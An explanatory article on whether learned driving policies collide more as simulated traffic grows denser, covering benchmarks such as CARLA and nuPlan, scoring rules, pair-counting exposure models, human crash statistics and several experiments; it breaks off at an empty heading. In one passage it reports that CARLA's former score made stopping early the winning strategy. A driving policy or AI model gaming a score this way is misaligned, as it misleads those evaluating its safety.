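# Does the safety of learned driving policies fall as traffic grows denser and more complex?

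## What is a learned driving policy, and how is its safety tested?

A learned driving policy is a program that chooses how a vehicle moves based on training, whereas older systems follow rules written by engineers. Developers train the policy on recordings of human drivers or by trial and error in a simulator, then count how often it crashes or breaks a traffic rule, often in short simulated scenes. Whether these counts stay low in denser traffic depends heavily on which other drivers are in the test and what the test records as a failure.

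A *planner* is any program, learned or rule-based, that chooses a vehicle's motion. The *ego vehicle* is the vehicle that the planner controls in a test, and an *agent* is any moving road user in the scene.

### What goes in and what comes out

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies with fairly typical inputs and outputs for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Ten times a second, the policy receives a list of numbers: the positions, sizes and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the 200 nearest pieces of lane and road edge, the state of any traffic light, the vehicle's own speed and dimensions, and the next two waypoints on its route. It returns one of 13 steering angles and one of 7 accelerations, for 91 possible actions. The policy uses no camera because the simulator supplies the true positions.

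The length of that list matters in crowded scenes, because a policy with room for 63 neighbours gets no information about the 64th. In the test suite from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), a scene can hold 128 agents, but the policy receives only the nearest 31.

Other planners output a short trajectory instead of a single action. In the nuPlan benchmark, the planner gives a sequence of future positions and headings, and a separate controller turns them into motion that a real car could perform (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*).

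### Three ways to train a policy

Imitation learning trains the policy to do what a human driver did in the same scene. Its known weakness is *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives. A small error moves the car off the line a human would have taken, so the next scene is a little unlike anything in the recordings, and the next error tends to be larger.

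Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward instead of human examples. The policy tries actions, and training makes those that led to more reward more likely. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), each vehicle gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The reward had no other terms, such as one for respecting right of way.

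*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and making several passes of optimization over that experience. To keep one batch from changing the policy too far, it removes the incentive to raise or lower an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value, for instance a fifth.

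Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy drive the other cars. Cornelisse and colleagues let one shared policy control up to 64 agents in a scene, with each agent acting on its own view. Sisask and colleagues put 32 agents into a 200-by-200-metre square and drew each agent's reward weights at random, so that some drivers avoided collisions above all else and others largely ignored them. This variety was meant to keep the policy from training only with well-behaved copies of itself.

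### One test run

An open-loop test compares the planner's output with what a human driver did in a recorded drive, and the output has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next, so only this kind of test can produce a collision that the planner caused.

Take a run under the protocol of Distelzweig and colleagues. The simulator loads one moment of recorded traffic, with the road map, everyone's position and speed, and a goal for the ego vehicle. It gives the ego vehicle to the planner and the other vehicles to a traffic model. The planner receives the scene and picks an action. A simple model of vehicle dynamics moves the ego vehicle forward by a tenth of a second, the traffic model moves everyone else by the same interval, and the new positions become the next input. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, write this step as

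$$s^{0}_{t+1} = C(\pi(m, x)), \qquad \{s^{i}_{t+1}\} = F(m, x),$$

where $m$ is the map, $x$ the recent motion of all agents, $\pi$ the planner, $C$ the controller that carries out its plan, and $F$ the traffic model. The ego vehicle is number 0.

A run succeeds if the ego vehicle comes within 2 metres of its goal at low speed. It fails if the vehicle touches another agent or crosses the edge of the road, and in this protocol either event stops the run at once. Cornelisse and colleagues allow 91 steps, about nine seconds, and classify a vehicle as "other" if it has not arrived, crashed or left the road by then.

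Some tests continue after a failure. On the public leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a vehicle that runs a red light is penalised but keeps going. The simulator ends the run early if the vehicle strays more than 30 metres from its route or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. In the sample record in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the vehicle ran a red light and left its 531-metre route, and the run ended after about 86 seconds with a quarter of the distance covered. A CARLA run can therefore include several collisions, while a test that stops at the first failure can include only one, so figures from the two are not directly comparable.

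### The testbeds

CARLA simulates driving in synthetic towns. On its leaderboard, planners drive set routes through city, suburb, motorway and countryside, with staged difficulties such as merging lanes, roundabouts and emergency vehicles. Bench2Drive, a test set inside CARLA, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of interactive scenario.

nuPlan starts from real traffic: 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, which its makers sorted into 73 scenario types. Two test sets drawn from it matter most. Dauner and colleagues introduced Val14 in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023); it has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, each a 15-second simulation, and most of them are ordinary driving. The other, interPlan, has only 80 scenarios, which its designers altered by hand to be hard. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026),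 in *Mosaic*, break it down into eight groups of ten, among them construction zones, jaywalking pedestrians and crashed cars, and also low, medium and high traffic density. Ten scenarios per density level is thin, and one unlucky run moves a group's collision rate by ten percentage points.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has fewer hours of driving, a little over 570, and shorter scenes. It contains more than 100,000 scenes, recorded in six American cities. Researchers originally used the dataset to test motion prediction, but its nine-second clips also serve as starting points for closed-loop tests.

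Reinforcement learning needs billions of steps of experience, so two fast simulators appear often in this literature. Both drop realistic graphics and represent the world as boxes and lines. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reported over a million simulation steps per second, counting the steps of all agents. Its successor, PufferDrive, cut training on 10,000 Waymo scenes from about 24 hours to about 15 minutes, according to *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). This speed came with omissions, such as traffic lights, which were still on the PufferDrive roadmap at the end of 2025. The 2026 test suite of Distelzweig and colleagues has neither traffic lights nor stop signs, so it can't test whether a policy runs red lights. Sisask and colleagues added their own traffic lights.

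### Who drives the other cars

Under *log replay*, the other agents repeat their recorded movements. The traffic is fully realistic until the ego vehicle does something the original driver did not. If it brakes where that driver kept going, the recorded car behind may drive through it.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives the traffic some capacity to react. Each car follows the centre of its lane and sets its acceleration by

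$$\text{acceleration} = a \, \bigl( 1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (g_0/g)^2 \bigr).$$

$v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $g$ the gap to the car ahead and $g_0$ the target gap. $a$ sets how hard the car accelerates, and $\delta$ sets how that acceleration falls as the car nears $v_0$. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up to $v_0$. When the gap shrinks to $g_0$, the bracket turns negative and the car slows. In nuPlan only vehicles follow this rule, while pedestrians and cyclists still move as recorded in the log.

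Distelzweig and colleagues find IDM cars too predictable and cooperative, so a planner can look robust by adapting to one docile kind of traffic. Peng and colleagues find them uncooperative at junctions. Both can be right, since an IDM car responds only to what is ahead of it in its lane, so it accommodates a vehicle it is following but not one coming from the side.

The remaining option is to control the surrounding traffic with a learned model. Peng and colleagues trained a model on recorded driving and used it to control the agents most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and heading, while the rest replayed the log. Distelzweig and colleagues offer both an imitation-trained traffic model and self-play traffic in aggressive, normal and cautious versions. The choice of traffic model changes the result even when the planner stays the same. Peng and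 colleagues tested one planner and measured an ego collision rate of 2.33% among IDM cars and 1.45% among their learned ones.

### What counts as a failure

The *collision rate* is the share of runs, or of vehicles, that end up in contact with something. Whether a study counts runs or vehicles affects any comparison across scene sizes. Blame doesn't matter, so a car that is hit from behind while waiting at a light counts as having collided.

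The *at-fault collision rate* counts only the runs in which the ego vehicle caused the collision, as determined by a geometric rule. In the version used by Distelzweig and colleagues, which follows nuPlan's, a stationary ego vehicle is never at fault. The ego vehicle is always at fault if it hits a stopped agent or a moving agent ahead of it. Contact from the side or from behind counts only if the ego vehicle was changing lanes, but any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts. The rule is sensible for queues but less so for junctions, where an ego vehicle that drove straight across without yielding and was hit in the side by another car would not be considered at fault.

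The test can also overcount at-fault collisions. Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16 of their planner's remaining at-fault collisions on Val14. Five began with the ego vehicle already in a collision or an instant from one, five involved phantom or unstable objects in the recorded data, and two were the other agent's fault. The other four had none of these problems. Scenes with more tracked objects plausibly offer more chances for such artifacts, so part of any rise in collisions with density may come from the data.

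A *rule violation* is an act such as running a red light, driving the wrong way or leaving the drivable area. CARLA records running red lights, running stop signs and failing to yield to emergency vehicles, while nuPlan scores wrong-way driving, leaving the drivable area and speeding. Definitions of the same violation can also differ. Sisask and colleagues penalized a vehicle in training for touching the stop line on red. They report that CARLA also penalizes a vehicle that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

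*Success rate* has the least consistent definition of these terms. In Bench2Drive, it is the share of routes completed without any infraction, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). Peng and colleagues use it for the share of scenarios with a score above zero. That standard is much easier to meet, because a lesser collision can halve a nuPlan score without reducing it to zero.

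### How a composite score can mislead

Benchmarks like to rank planners by one number. nuPlan's *composite score* multiplies a set of pass-or-fail terms by a weighted average of graded ones:

$$\text{score} = \prod_i p_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j q_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The $p_i$ cover at-fault collisions, drivable area, driving direction and whether the car made progress at all. The $q_j$ cover time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

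Suppose a planner drives 100 scenarios in light traffic and 100 in heavy traffic, and causes two collisions in each set. In light traffic, the other 98 runs are perfect. In heavy traffic, the planner gets stuck in 20 runs and covers half the expected distance in the other 78, so each of those 78 runs scores (5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 0.84.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an at-fault collision (score 0) | 2 | 2 |
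| Runs stuck without progress (score 0) | 0 | 20 |
| Score of each remaining run | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Mean score, out of 100 | 98 | 66 |

The score drops by a third, but the collision rate stays the same. Real planners show the same pattern. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a hybrid planner whose overall score fell from 92.49 on Val14 to 43.24 on interPlan, while its no-collision score fell only from 98.39 to 97.50. Its progress along the route halved. Reading the overall score as a measure of safety would be misleading here.

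CARLA's score had a different flaw. Until March 2025, it was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below one for each infraction. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that at a constant infraction rate, this score could fall as the car drove further. With a factor of 0.60 per vehicle collision, as in Bench2Drive, two collisions in half a route give 50 × 0.36 = 18 points, while four collisions in the whole route give 13. Entrants noticed, and CARLA acknowledged that stopping early had become the best strategy. The current formula divides the percentage completed by one plus the sum of the penalties, with a penalty of 0.70 for each vehicle collision, so the same two drives earn about 21 and 26 points.

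How a test scores slow driving also matters, because heavy traffic causes it. Some CARLA protocols count low speed as an infraction, while others report it separately. The same model scored 65.89 under the first kind of protocol and 73.86 under the second.

### More vehicles, more interaction, more copies of the policy

"Denser and more complex traffic" runs together changes that can occur separately.

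*More vehicles* means either a higher agent count or a higher traffic density. The two differ because a longer stretch of road at the same density holds more vehicles. Extra vehicles do not necessarily make driving harder. For example, Sisask and colleagues placed up to 48 stationary vehicles near the roadside in their training scenes, and a car passing a row of parked vehicles has little to respond to.

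*More interaction* means more encounters in which one road user has to change course or speed because of another. Even two cars can interact a lot at a narrow junction. Distelzweig and colleagues ranked Waymo scenes by how interactive they were, giving a weight of 0.30 to the number of agents whose paths crossed the ego vehicle's, 0.20 to time spent within three seconds of a collision, and 0.10 to the number of agents within 40 metres.

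*More policy-controlled vehicles* means that the policy under test drives more of the vehicles in a scene. In the nuPlan and CARLA tests it drives only one, however dense the traffic. In self-play it can drive dozens, but Kazemkhani and colleagues note that in most Waymo scenes between 25 and 75% of the agents are not controllable, often because they are parked, so a scene with 40 recorded agents may have anywhere from 10 to 30 under the policy's control. Adding copies of the policy also changes how the surrounding traffic behaves. Copies behave alike, which can make it easy for them to drive among one another, and the self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues did cause its fewest collisions when the traffic around it had learned to drive the same way.

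## How much should collisions rise simply because there are more vehicles?

If five times as many vehicles share the same stretch of road, each could collide with about five times as many others. Its collision rate should then rise about fivefold even if none of them drives any worse. Only a steeper rise would point to worse driving.

### Counting pairs

Suppose that any two vehicles in a scene have the same probability $p$ of colliding during a run, and that the fate of one pair has no effect on any other. In a scene of $n$ vehicles, the ego vehicle belongs to $n-1$ pairs, and the scene as a whole contains $n(n-1)/2$. The risk that the ego vehicle collides, and the risk that anyone does, are

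$$R_{\text{ego}} = 1-(1-p)^{n-1}, \qquad R_{\text{scene}} = 1-(1-p)^{n(n-1)/2}.$$

If $p$ is 0.0001, the ego vehicle collides in about 0.09% of runs with 10 vehicles and about 0.49% with 50. The risk of a collision anywhere in the scene rises from 0.45% to 11.5%. The first measure increases about fivefold and the second about 26-fold, even though the drivers are no less careful.

Air-traffic researchers call this the gas model, because molecules in an ideal gas meet in the same way. Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2018), in *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs*, derive $p$ for aircraft in level flight:

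$$p = \frac{2\,S\,\bar{v}\,t}{A}.$$

Here $S$ is the required separation between aircraft, $\bar{v}$ is their average relative speed, $t$ is how far ahead the calculation extends, and $A$ is the area. The formula assumes that nobody takes avoiding action, so it measures how often vehicles get in each other's way but not how well anyone responds.

The area matters a great deal for driving tests. If the scene grows along with the number of vehicles, $p$ shrinks and the result changes completely:

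| | 10 vehicles | 50 vehicles, same area | 50 vehicles, five times the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ for each pair | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Risk for the ego vehicle | 0.09% | 0.49% | 0.10% |
| Risk of any collision in the scene | 0.45% | 11.5% | 2.4% |

In a larger scene with the same traffic density, each driver's risk is almost unchanged, but the scene as a whole has about five times as many collisions. The number of agents therefore can't give a baseline for expected collisions unless the area is also known.

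The number of conflicts also depends on relative speed. Aircraft that fly in all directions at speed $v$ have an average relative speed of $1.27v$. If their headings are restricted to a range of 45 degrees, the formula of Sunil and colleagues gives $0.26v$, which means about a fifth as many conflicts. Motorways similarly separate traffic by direction, while junctions bring vehicles travelling in different directions together, so a fair comparison between densities has to keep the type of road fixed.

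### The exponent b

One number can summarise how fast risk rises. If the collision rate per vehicle is $r_1$ with $n_1$ vehicles and $r_2$ with $n_2$, then

$$b = \frac{\log(r_2/r_1)}{\log(n_2/n_1)}.$$

At $b = 0$ each vehicle's risk stays the same however many others there are. At $b = 1$ it doubles when the number of vehicles doubles, and at $b = 2$ it quadruples. The ego vehicle in the fixed-area example has a $b$ of 1.05, slightly above 1 because the number of *other* vehicles grew from 9 to 49, a little more than the fivefold growth in the total.

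Traffic researchers usually fit an exponent to the total number of crashes instead. The total is the rate per vehicle times the number of vehicles, so their exponent is $b + 1$. Tang and van Ommeren (2020), in *Accident Externality of Driving*, subtract 1 from this exponent and call the result the accident rate elasticity.

Even on real roads, where cars follow lanes instead of drifting like gas molecules, $b$ should be near 1. Leich, Nippold and colleagues (2023) derive this for two crossing streams of cars in *Physical models of traffic safety at crossings*. Suppose each car takes one second to clear the crossing and one arrives in each stream every ten seconds on average. Each stream then needs the crossing 10% of the time, and if the streams are independent, both need it at once 1% of the time. If both flows double, each stream needs it 20% of the time, and both need it at once 4% of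 the time. Conflicts quadruple while the number of cars doubles, so conflicts per car double, which means $b = 1$. If only one flow doubles, total conflicts double.

A driver's competence affects how many conflicts become crashes. Leich and colleagues estimate crashes by multiplying the number of conflicts by a constant $\alpha$, the chance that a conflict ends in a crash, which they put between one in a thousand and one in a million. "Exposure alone" means that $\alpha$ stays constant as traffic gets denser, whereas $\alpha$ rises if the driver gets worse in dense traffic.

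In their simulations, conflicts followed the formula only at low flows. At intermediate flows, conflicts grew faster than the product of the two flows because cars braking for the crossing obstructed those behind. Close to the road's capacity, the growth levelled off. The simulated drivers followed the same rules throughout, so a $b$ somewhat above 1 does not prove that driving got worse.

### What pushes b up or down

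Clustering raises the expected number of collisions, even at the same average density. Ten cars spread evenly over two blocks form 20 pairs that share a block, but nine cars in one block and one in the other form 36, which gives 80% more chances to collide. Real traffic bunches behind lights and slow lorries, and if it bunches more at busy times, risk rises faster than we would expect from the number of vehicles alone.

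Occlusion affects $\alpha$. A van in the next lane hides the cyclist beyond it, and as the number of vans grows, more cyclists are hidden. Capping how many neighbours a learned policy observes can have the same effect, even in simulators with perfect sensors.

The assumption that pairs of vehicles collide independently fails when one crash causes another. When a crash blocks a lane, the next car has less room to stop in dense traffic than in light traffic. Tests that stop at the first collision don't measure this effect.

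In a single-lane queue, by contrast, a car can collide only with the car ahead or the car behind, however long the queue is. More traffic therefore raises each car's risk only by shrinking the gaps.

Lower speed has two opposite effects. For a given flow, slower cars spend longer in the crossing, so Leich and colleagues' formula gives more conflicts. But drivers also have longer to react, and an impact does less harm. The second effect is well supported. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, a meta-analysis of studies using data from after 2000, found that speed was still strongly linked to both deaths and injury accidents.

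### What happens to human drivers

*Traffic volume and crashes* (Høye and Hesjevoll, 2020) pools the largest collection of fitted exponents, taken from 521 statistical models of crashes on road sections across 118 studies. Each model relates the number of crashes to the average daily traffic over a year. The last two columns below follow from the pooled exponents.

| Type of crash | Exponent for the number of crashes | $b$ | Change in crashes per kilometre driven when traffic doubles |
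|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 0.875 | −0.13 | −8% |
| Several vehicles | 1.210 | +0.21 | +16% |
| One vehicle | 0.552 | −0.45 | −27% |
| Fatal | 0.777 | −0.22 | −14% |

The split between single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes is the most useful result here. Pair counting doesn't apply to single-vehicle crashes, such as when a tired driver leaves an empty road at night, and these become rarer per kilometre as traffic grows. A study that combines both types can therefore report that busy roads are safer even while the risk of hitting another car is rising. Simulation results that add vehicles leaving the road to vehicles colliding can mislead in the same way.

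Even for multi-vehicle crashes, though, $b$ is only about 0.2, far below the 1 expected from exposure. On motorways the pooled value is higher, about 0.37, but still well below 1.

Part of that gap probably comes from the data. Busy roads tend to have wider lanes, gentler curves and barriers between directions, so comparing them with quiet roads is partly comparing good roads with worse ones. Tang and van Ommeren add that drivers may choose routes they know to be safe, which would also make busy roads look safer. The traffic counts are also rough. Leich and colleagues simulated crashes at 1,000 sites with a known exponent, multiplied each site's traffic figure by a random number between 0.25 and 1.75, and fitted the exponent again. These errors alone changed the exponent, and they consider such errors the simplest explanation for why real-world exponents fall below the theoretical ones.

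Finer measurements give a very different result. A National Academies report on congestion matched crashes on freeways around Seattle, Minneapolis–St. Paul and Sacramento to the traffic density in the same 15-minute period. In the combined data, the crash rate rises from 0.72 per million vehicle-miles below 20 cars per mile of lane to 5.77 above 76. The rate rises eightfold while density rises less than fourfold, so $b$ is about 1.56. It is about 1.8 between 20 and 40 cars and about 1.3 in the rest of that range. Fatal and injury crashes rose almost as steeply as the total, from 0.24 to 1.86 per million vehicle-miles, although the researchers had expected slow traffic to keep injuries down.

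Jams caused by crashes explain little of the rise. Around Sacramento, the researchers traced only 59 quarter-hours of unusual congestion to a crash outside roadworks, and none of these were at the highest densities. A more serious problem is that freeways around Kansas City showed no clear rise, and the researchers left them out of the combined curve. They attribute the difference to a shortage of heavy congestion there.

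Results from other freeways also differ. *Relationship between Freeway Flow Parameters and Safety* reports that the crash rate in Colorado stayed flat as flow increased until speed and density together passed a threshold. *Relating safety and capacity on urban freeways* reports that crashes and crash rates in New Jersey both fell as traffic approached capacity, possibly because cars slowed down.

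Changes in traffic on the same streets are a better test, because the road stays the same. Tang and van Ommeren estimate that when London began charging drivers to enter its centre in 2003, traffic there fell by 9.4% and accidents by 6.0%, which gives a $b$ of −0.36. Slight injuries fell by 7.6%, but serious injuries and deaths rose by 6.5%, which gives a $b$ of −1.65. Tang and van Ommeren's explanation is that the thinner traffic moved faster. The charge exempted bicycles and motorcycles, so a change in the mix of road users could have contributed to these results, but they looked for such a change and concluded that it was an unlikely explanation.

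*The accident externality of driving* (Romem and Shurtz, 2016) used a similar experiment in Israel, where traffic drops sharply each week when the Jewish Sabbath begins and rises when it ends. According to Tang and van Ommeren's summary, $b$ ranged from −0.3 to 1, and an extra driver raised the risk for others only in the heavy traffic after the Sabbath. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2006) also found that the effect depends on how busy the roads already are, using data from the United States. A typical additional driver in California raised other drivers' insurance costs by a total of $1,725 to $3,239 a year, while the effect in states with little traffic was quite small.

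Collisions with pedestrians rise less steeply. Elvik and Bjørnskau (2017), in *Safety-in-numbers*, pooled studies that fitted separate exponents to motor traffic and pedestrians, and found values of 0.50 and 0.51. If both double, accidents roughly double, whereas the crossing-streams formula predicts that they quadruple. Each pedestrian's risk then stays about the same, with $b$ close to 0. Drivers may watch more carefully where they expect pedestrians, or people may prefer to walk where it is already safe. An updated analysis, *Safety-in-numbers* (2019), found the effect in nearly every study but could not determine its cause, because almost all the studies compare different places at one time.

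The exponent $b$ for human drivers ranges from below zero on congested city streets to around 1.5 on some American freeways. It depends on the road, the type of crash and whether researchers measured traffic by the year or by the quarter-hour. A $b$ of 1 is a reasonable null hypothesis for collisions between vehicles in a fixed area, but it is often wrong for human drivers, usually because it is too high.

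### How the unit of counting changes the answer

Cornelisse and colleagues report the collision rate of their self-play policy in two ways. The first is the share of agents that collided in each scene, averaged over scenes. They point out that this gives too much weight to scenes with few agents, because one colliding agent counts as a half in a scene of two and a tenth in a scene of ten. The second is the number of colliding agents in the whole dataset divided by the total number of agents. On the training scenes, the collision rate was 0.38% by scene and 0.26% by agent, while the rate of leaving the road was 0.26% by scene and 0.35% by agent.

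A scene average can exceed the agent average only if, on balance, agents in smaller scenes collided more often. Taken at face value, these gaps therefore mean that collisions per agent fell as agent count rose. That probably doesn't mean the policy drove better in crowds, because the figures include many agents that started right beside their goals and only had to stay put. Crowded scenes may contain more of these agents. The researchers found the worst collision rates at junctions, on fast highways and in crowded scenes.

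A third count gives a still higher failure rate. On scenes held out from training, the collision rate averaged by scene was 0.44%, but in about 9% of scenes at least one agent collided, left the road or failed to reach its goal. The 9% is the relevant figure for anyone who wants a whole simulated scene to run without failures, and by the pair-counting argument it should also grow fastest with the number of agents.

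None of these rates accounts for driving time or distance. Excluding agents that barely had to move, the policy's collision rate was 0.5% in runs of about nine seconds, or one collision per half hour of driving. At an average of 30 km/h, that is one collision every 15 km. For human drivers, Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. These figures differ by a factor of 32, partly because San Francisco is harder to drive in and very likely also because police reports miss minor bumps. Simulators count every contact, so even the San Francisco figure favours human drivers in this comparison.

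Dense traffic is slow, so the effect of density also depends on whether crashes are counted per mile or per hour. On the freeway curve, the crash rate per mile rises eightfold between 20 and 76 cars per mile of lane. If cars average 65 mph at the lower density and 20 mph at the higher, a driver in the denser traffic covers less than a third as many miles in an hour. The crash rate per hour then rises only about 2.5-fold, and $b$ drops from 1.56 to about 0.68. The same crashes are therefore well above the exposure baseline per mile but below it per hour. Simulated runs have a fixed maximum length in seconds, so their collision rates resemble the hourly figure more than the figure per mile, and they need to be converted before they are compared with human rates per mile.

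### Three tests of degradation

"Safety falls as traffic gets denser" can mean three things, and it can be true of a policy in one sense but not another. For example, a policy might collide in 0.5% of runs with 10 vehicles and 1.5% of runs with 50 in the same area.

*Worse in absolute terms* means that the collision rate per vehicle goes up, so $b$ is above 0. The imagined policy is worse in this sense, since its rate has tripled. This is what matters to a passenger, whose risk rises whether or not the extra crashes were expected.

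*Worse than exposure predicts* means that $b$ is clearly above 1. The policy's $b is 0.68, and pair counting alone would have raised its collision rate to about 2.7%, so it has become safer per potential encounter. This comparison bears most directly on competence, but it depends on an accurate count of encounters. *Effect of traffic volume on road safety* (2016) notes a proposal that encounters, rather than vehicles as such, explain the link between exposure and crashes. Where a simulator can log how often two vehicles actually had to react to each other, collisions per encounter are a better measure than $b$, because clustering and queues no longer distort the baseline.

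*Worse relative to human drivers* means that the policy's collision rate grows faster than that of people in the same traffic. This is the relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to let vehicles driven by such a policy replace human drivers. The imagined policy could get better or worse by this measure, depending on how the human rate grows. If the human rate followed the pooled exponent for multi-vehicle crashes, it would rise by about 40% between 10 and 50 vehicles, which is slower than the policy's. If it followed the freeway curve, it would rise about twelvefold, which is faster than the policy's.

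The comparison with human drivers is also the hardest one to run in simulation. The recorded drives in the Waymo dataset contain almost no collisions, and their 570 or so hours are too few to expect many. At 30 km/h, the recording cars would have covered about 17,000 km, less than the average distance between human crashes in San Francisco. No one can estimate a human crash rate from that, let alone one for each level of traffic density, so the comparison depends on crash records from public roads, including those of robotaxis.

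## What happens when only the traffic density is changed?

When a policy drives the same roads in heavier traffic, it completes fewer trips. In three experiments that changed little besides traffic density, success rates fell by 29 to 53% from the lightest traffic to the heaviest. Collisions explain most of that fall. But for five of the eight learned policies tested, collisions rose roughly in proportion to the number of other vehicles, as they would if the policies drove no worse in heavier traffic.

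The NoCrash benchmark tested driving policies in CARLA's towns in empty, regular and dense traffic as early as 2019, but those policies are long out of date.

### How the runs ended

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town. Part of its reward came from a vision-language model, a program that takes images and produces text. This model described the risks in the camera view and was used only during training. The researchers trained the policy with 20 cars in the town, then tested it on ten new routes there with 0, 20 and 40 cars. Three separately trained copies of the policy drove each route, for 30 runs per density.

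*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) tested policies at three CARLA junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. It defines density as the number of vehicles and fixed obstacles as a share of the maximum a scene allows, and the tests used densities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The best policy's reward penalised getting dangerously close to others as well as hitting them. The paper does not report the training density or the number of test runs.

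*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) has the largest samples, with 1,000 runs per planner at each traffic level. The car had 13 seconds to get through a simulated junction without lights. Runs began with 2, 5 or 10 other vehicles, and more kept arriving, at a higher rate in the harder settings. The best planner was a hybrid in which a learned policy chose a target speed and a model predictive controller did the rest. Such a controller uses optimization to plan a short stretch of steering and acceleration, carries out the first step and then plans again.

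| Test | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA town, 0 cars | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| CARLA town, 20 cars | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| CARLA town, 40 cars | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| CARLA junctions, density 0.5 | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| CARLA junctions, density 0.75 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| CARLA junctions, density 1.0 | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |
| Hybrid planner, 2 starting vehicles | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
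| Hybrid planner, 5 starting vehicles | 82.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Hybrid planner, 10 starting vehicles | 67.3% | 32.2% | 0.5% |

The last column means something different in each experiment. In the CARLA town, it covers runs in which the car stood almost still for more than 90 seconds or strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane. This happened in 30% of runs with no traffic, so the policy's success rate is a poor guide to its safety. When traffic increased from 20 to 40 cars, the success rate fell by 24 percentage points, and collisions account for only 10 of those points.

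At the CARLA junctions, all of these failures were cars leaving the road, not timeouts. Abouelazm and colleagues did not penalize timeouts, so that cars could wait for a gap, yet none of their policies timed out in more than 1% of runs at any density. For the hybrid planner, the column combines timeouts with leaving the road, but both were so rare that collisions caused nearly all of the lost success.

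### Collisions compared with exposure

Every run in these experiments ended at the first collision, so a collision rate of 60% could not double. The pair-counting formula allows for this. If a share $R$ of runs ends in a collision, and the number of other vehicles then grows by a factor $k$, exposure alone predicts a new rate of

$$R' = 1-(1-R)^k.$$

With twice the traffic, a rate of 20% should become 36%, and a rate of 60% should become 84%.

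The same experiments included other planners for comparison. Huang and colleagues retrained two older methods, VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO, in their town. VLM-RL's reward compares an overhead image with two fixed sentences, one about a clear road and one about a crash, while ChatScene-PPO uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving. Abouelazm and colleagues trained two policies with simpler rewards. Rahmani and colleagues tested a policy trained with PPO that did all the driving itself and a predictive controller with no learned part.

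| Planner | Growth in traffic | Collisions in lighter traffic | Exposure predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 2× | 20% | 36% | 30% |
| VLM-RL | 2× | 10% | 19% | 50% |
| ChatScene-PPO | 2× | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| Junction policy, full reward | 2× | 19.6% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Junction policy, no risk term | 2× | 35.5% | 58.4% | 62.7% |
| Junction policy, progress and rules only | 2× | 42.5% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
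| Hybrid planner | 5× | 5.2% | 23.4% | 32.2% |
| PPO alone | 5× | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.1% |
| Predictive controller, nothing learned | 5× | 10.5% | 42.6% | 36.4% |

VLM-RL is the clearest case of a policy that drove worse in dense traffic. It crashed in 3 of 30 runs with 20 cars and in 15 of 30 with 40, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The newer policy went from 6 crashes to 9. With so few runs, its true collision rate could have stayed the same or tripled, so the table can't show that its collisions increased less than expected from exposure to more cars.

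The figures from the town have two further problems. First, the training traffic included 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles, but Huang and colleagues describe their density levels only by the number of cars. If the other 60 road users stayed the same while the cars doubled, there were only a quarter more things to hit, and exposure predicts a collision rate of 24% instead of 36%. Second, the average run shrank from 187 metres to 127. Measured per kilometre, the newer policy's collisions rose from 1.1 to 2.4, which gives an exponent $b$ of about 1.1, compared with about 0.6 when measured per run.

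The three junction policies all came within about five points of the prediction. For these policies, the choice of reward mattered about as much as the traffic density. The policy with the full reward crashed in 38.8% of runs at full density, only slightly more than the 35.5% for the policy without the risk term at half that density.

Both learned planners in Rahmani and colleagues' study crashed more often than exposure predicts. Part of the excess may come from how the researchers increased the traffic. The number of starting vehicles rose fivefold, but the chance of a new vehicle arriving at each time step rose sixfold. If exposure also grew sixfold, the predicted crash rate would rise to 27.4% for the hybrid and 30.6% for PPO alone. That would account for nearly half of the hybrid's excess but only about a quarter of PPO's.

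### A controller that had learned nothing

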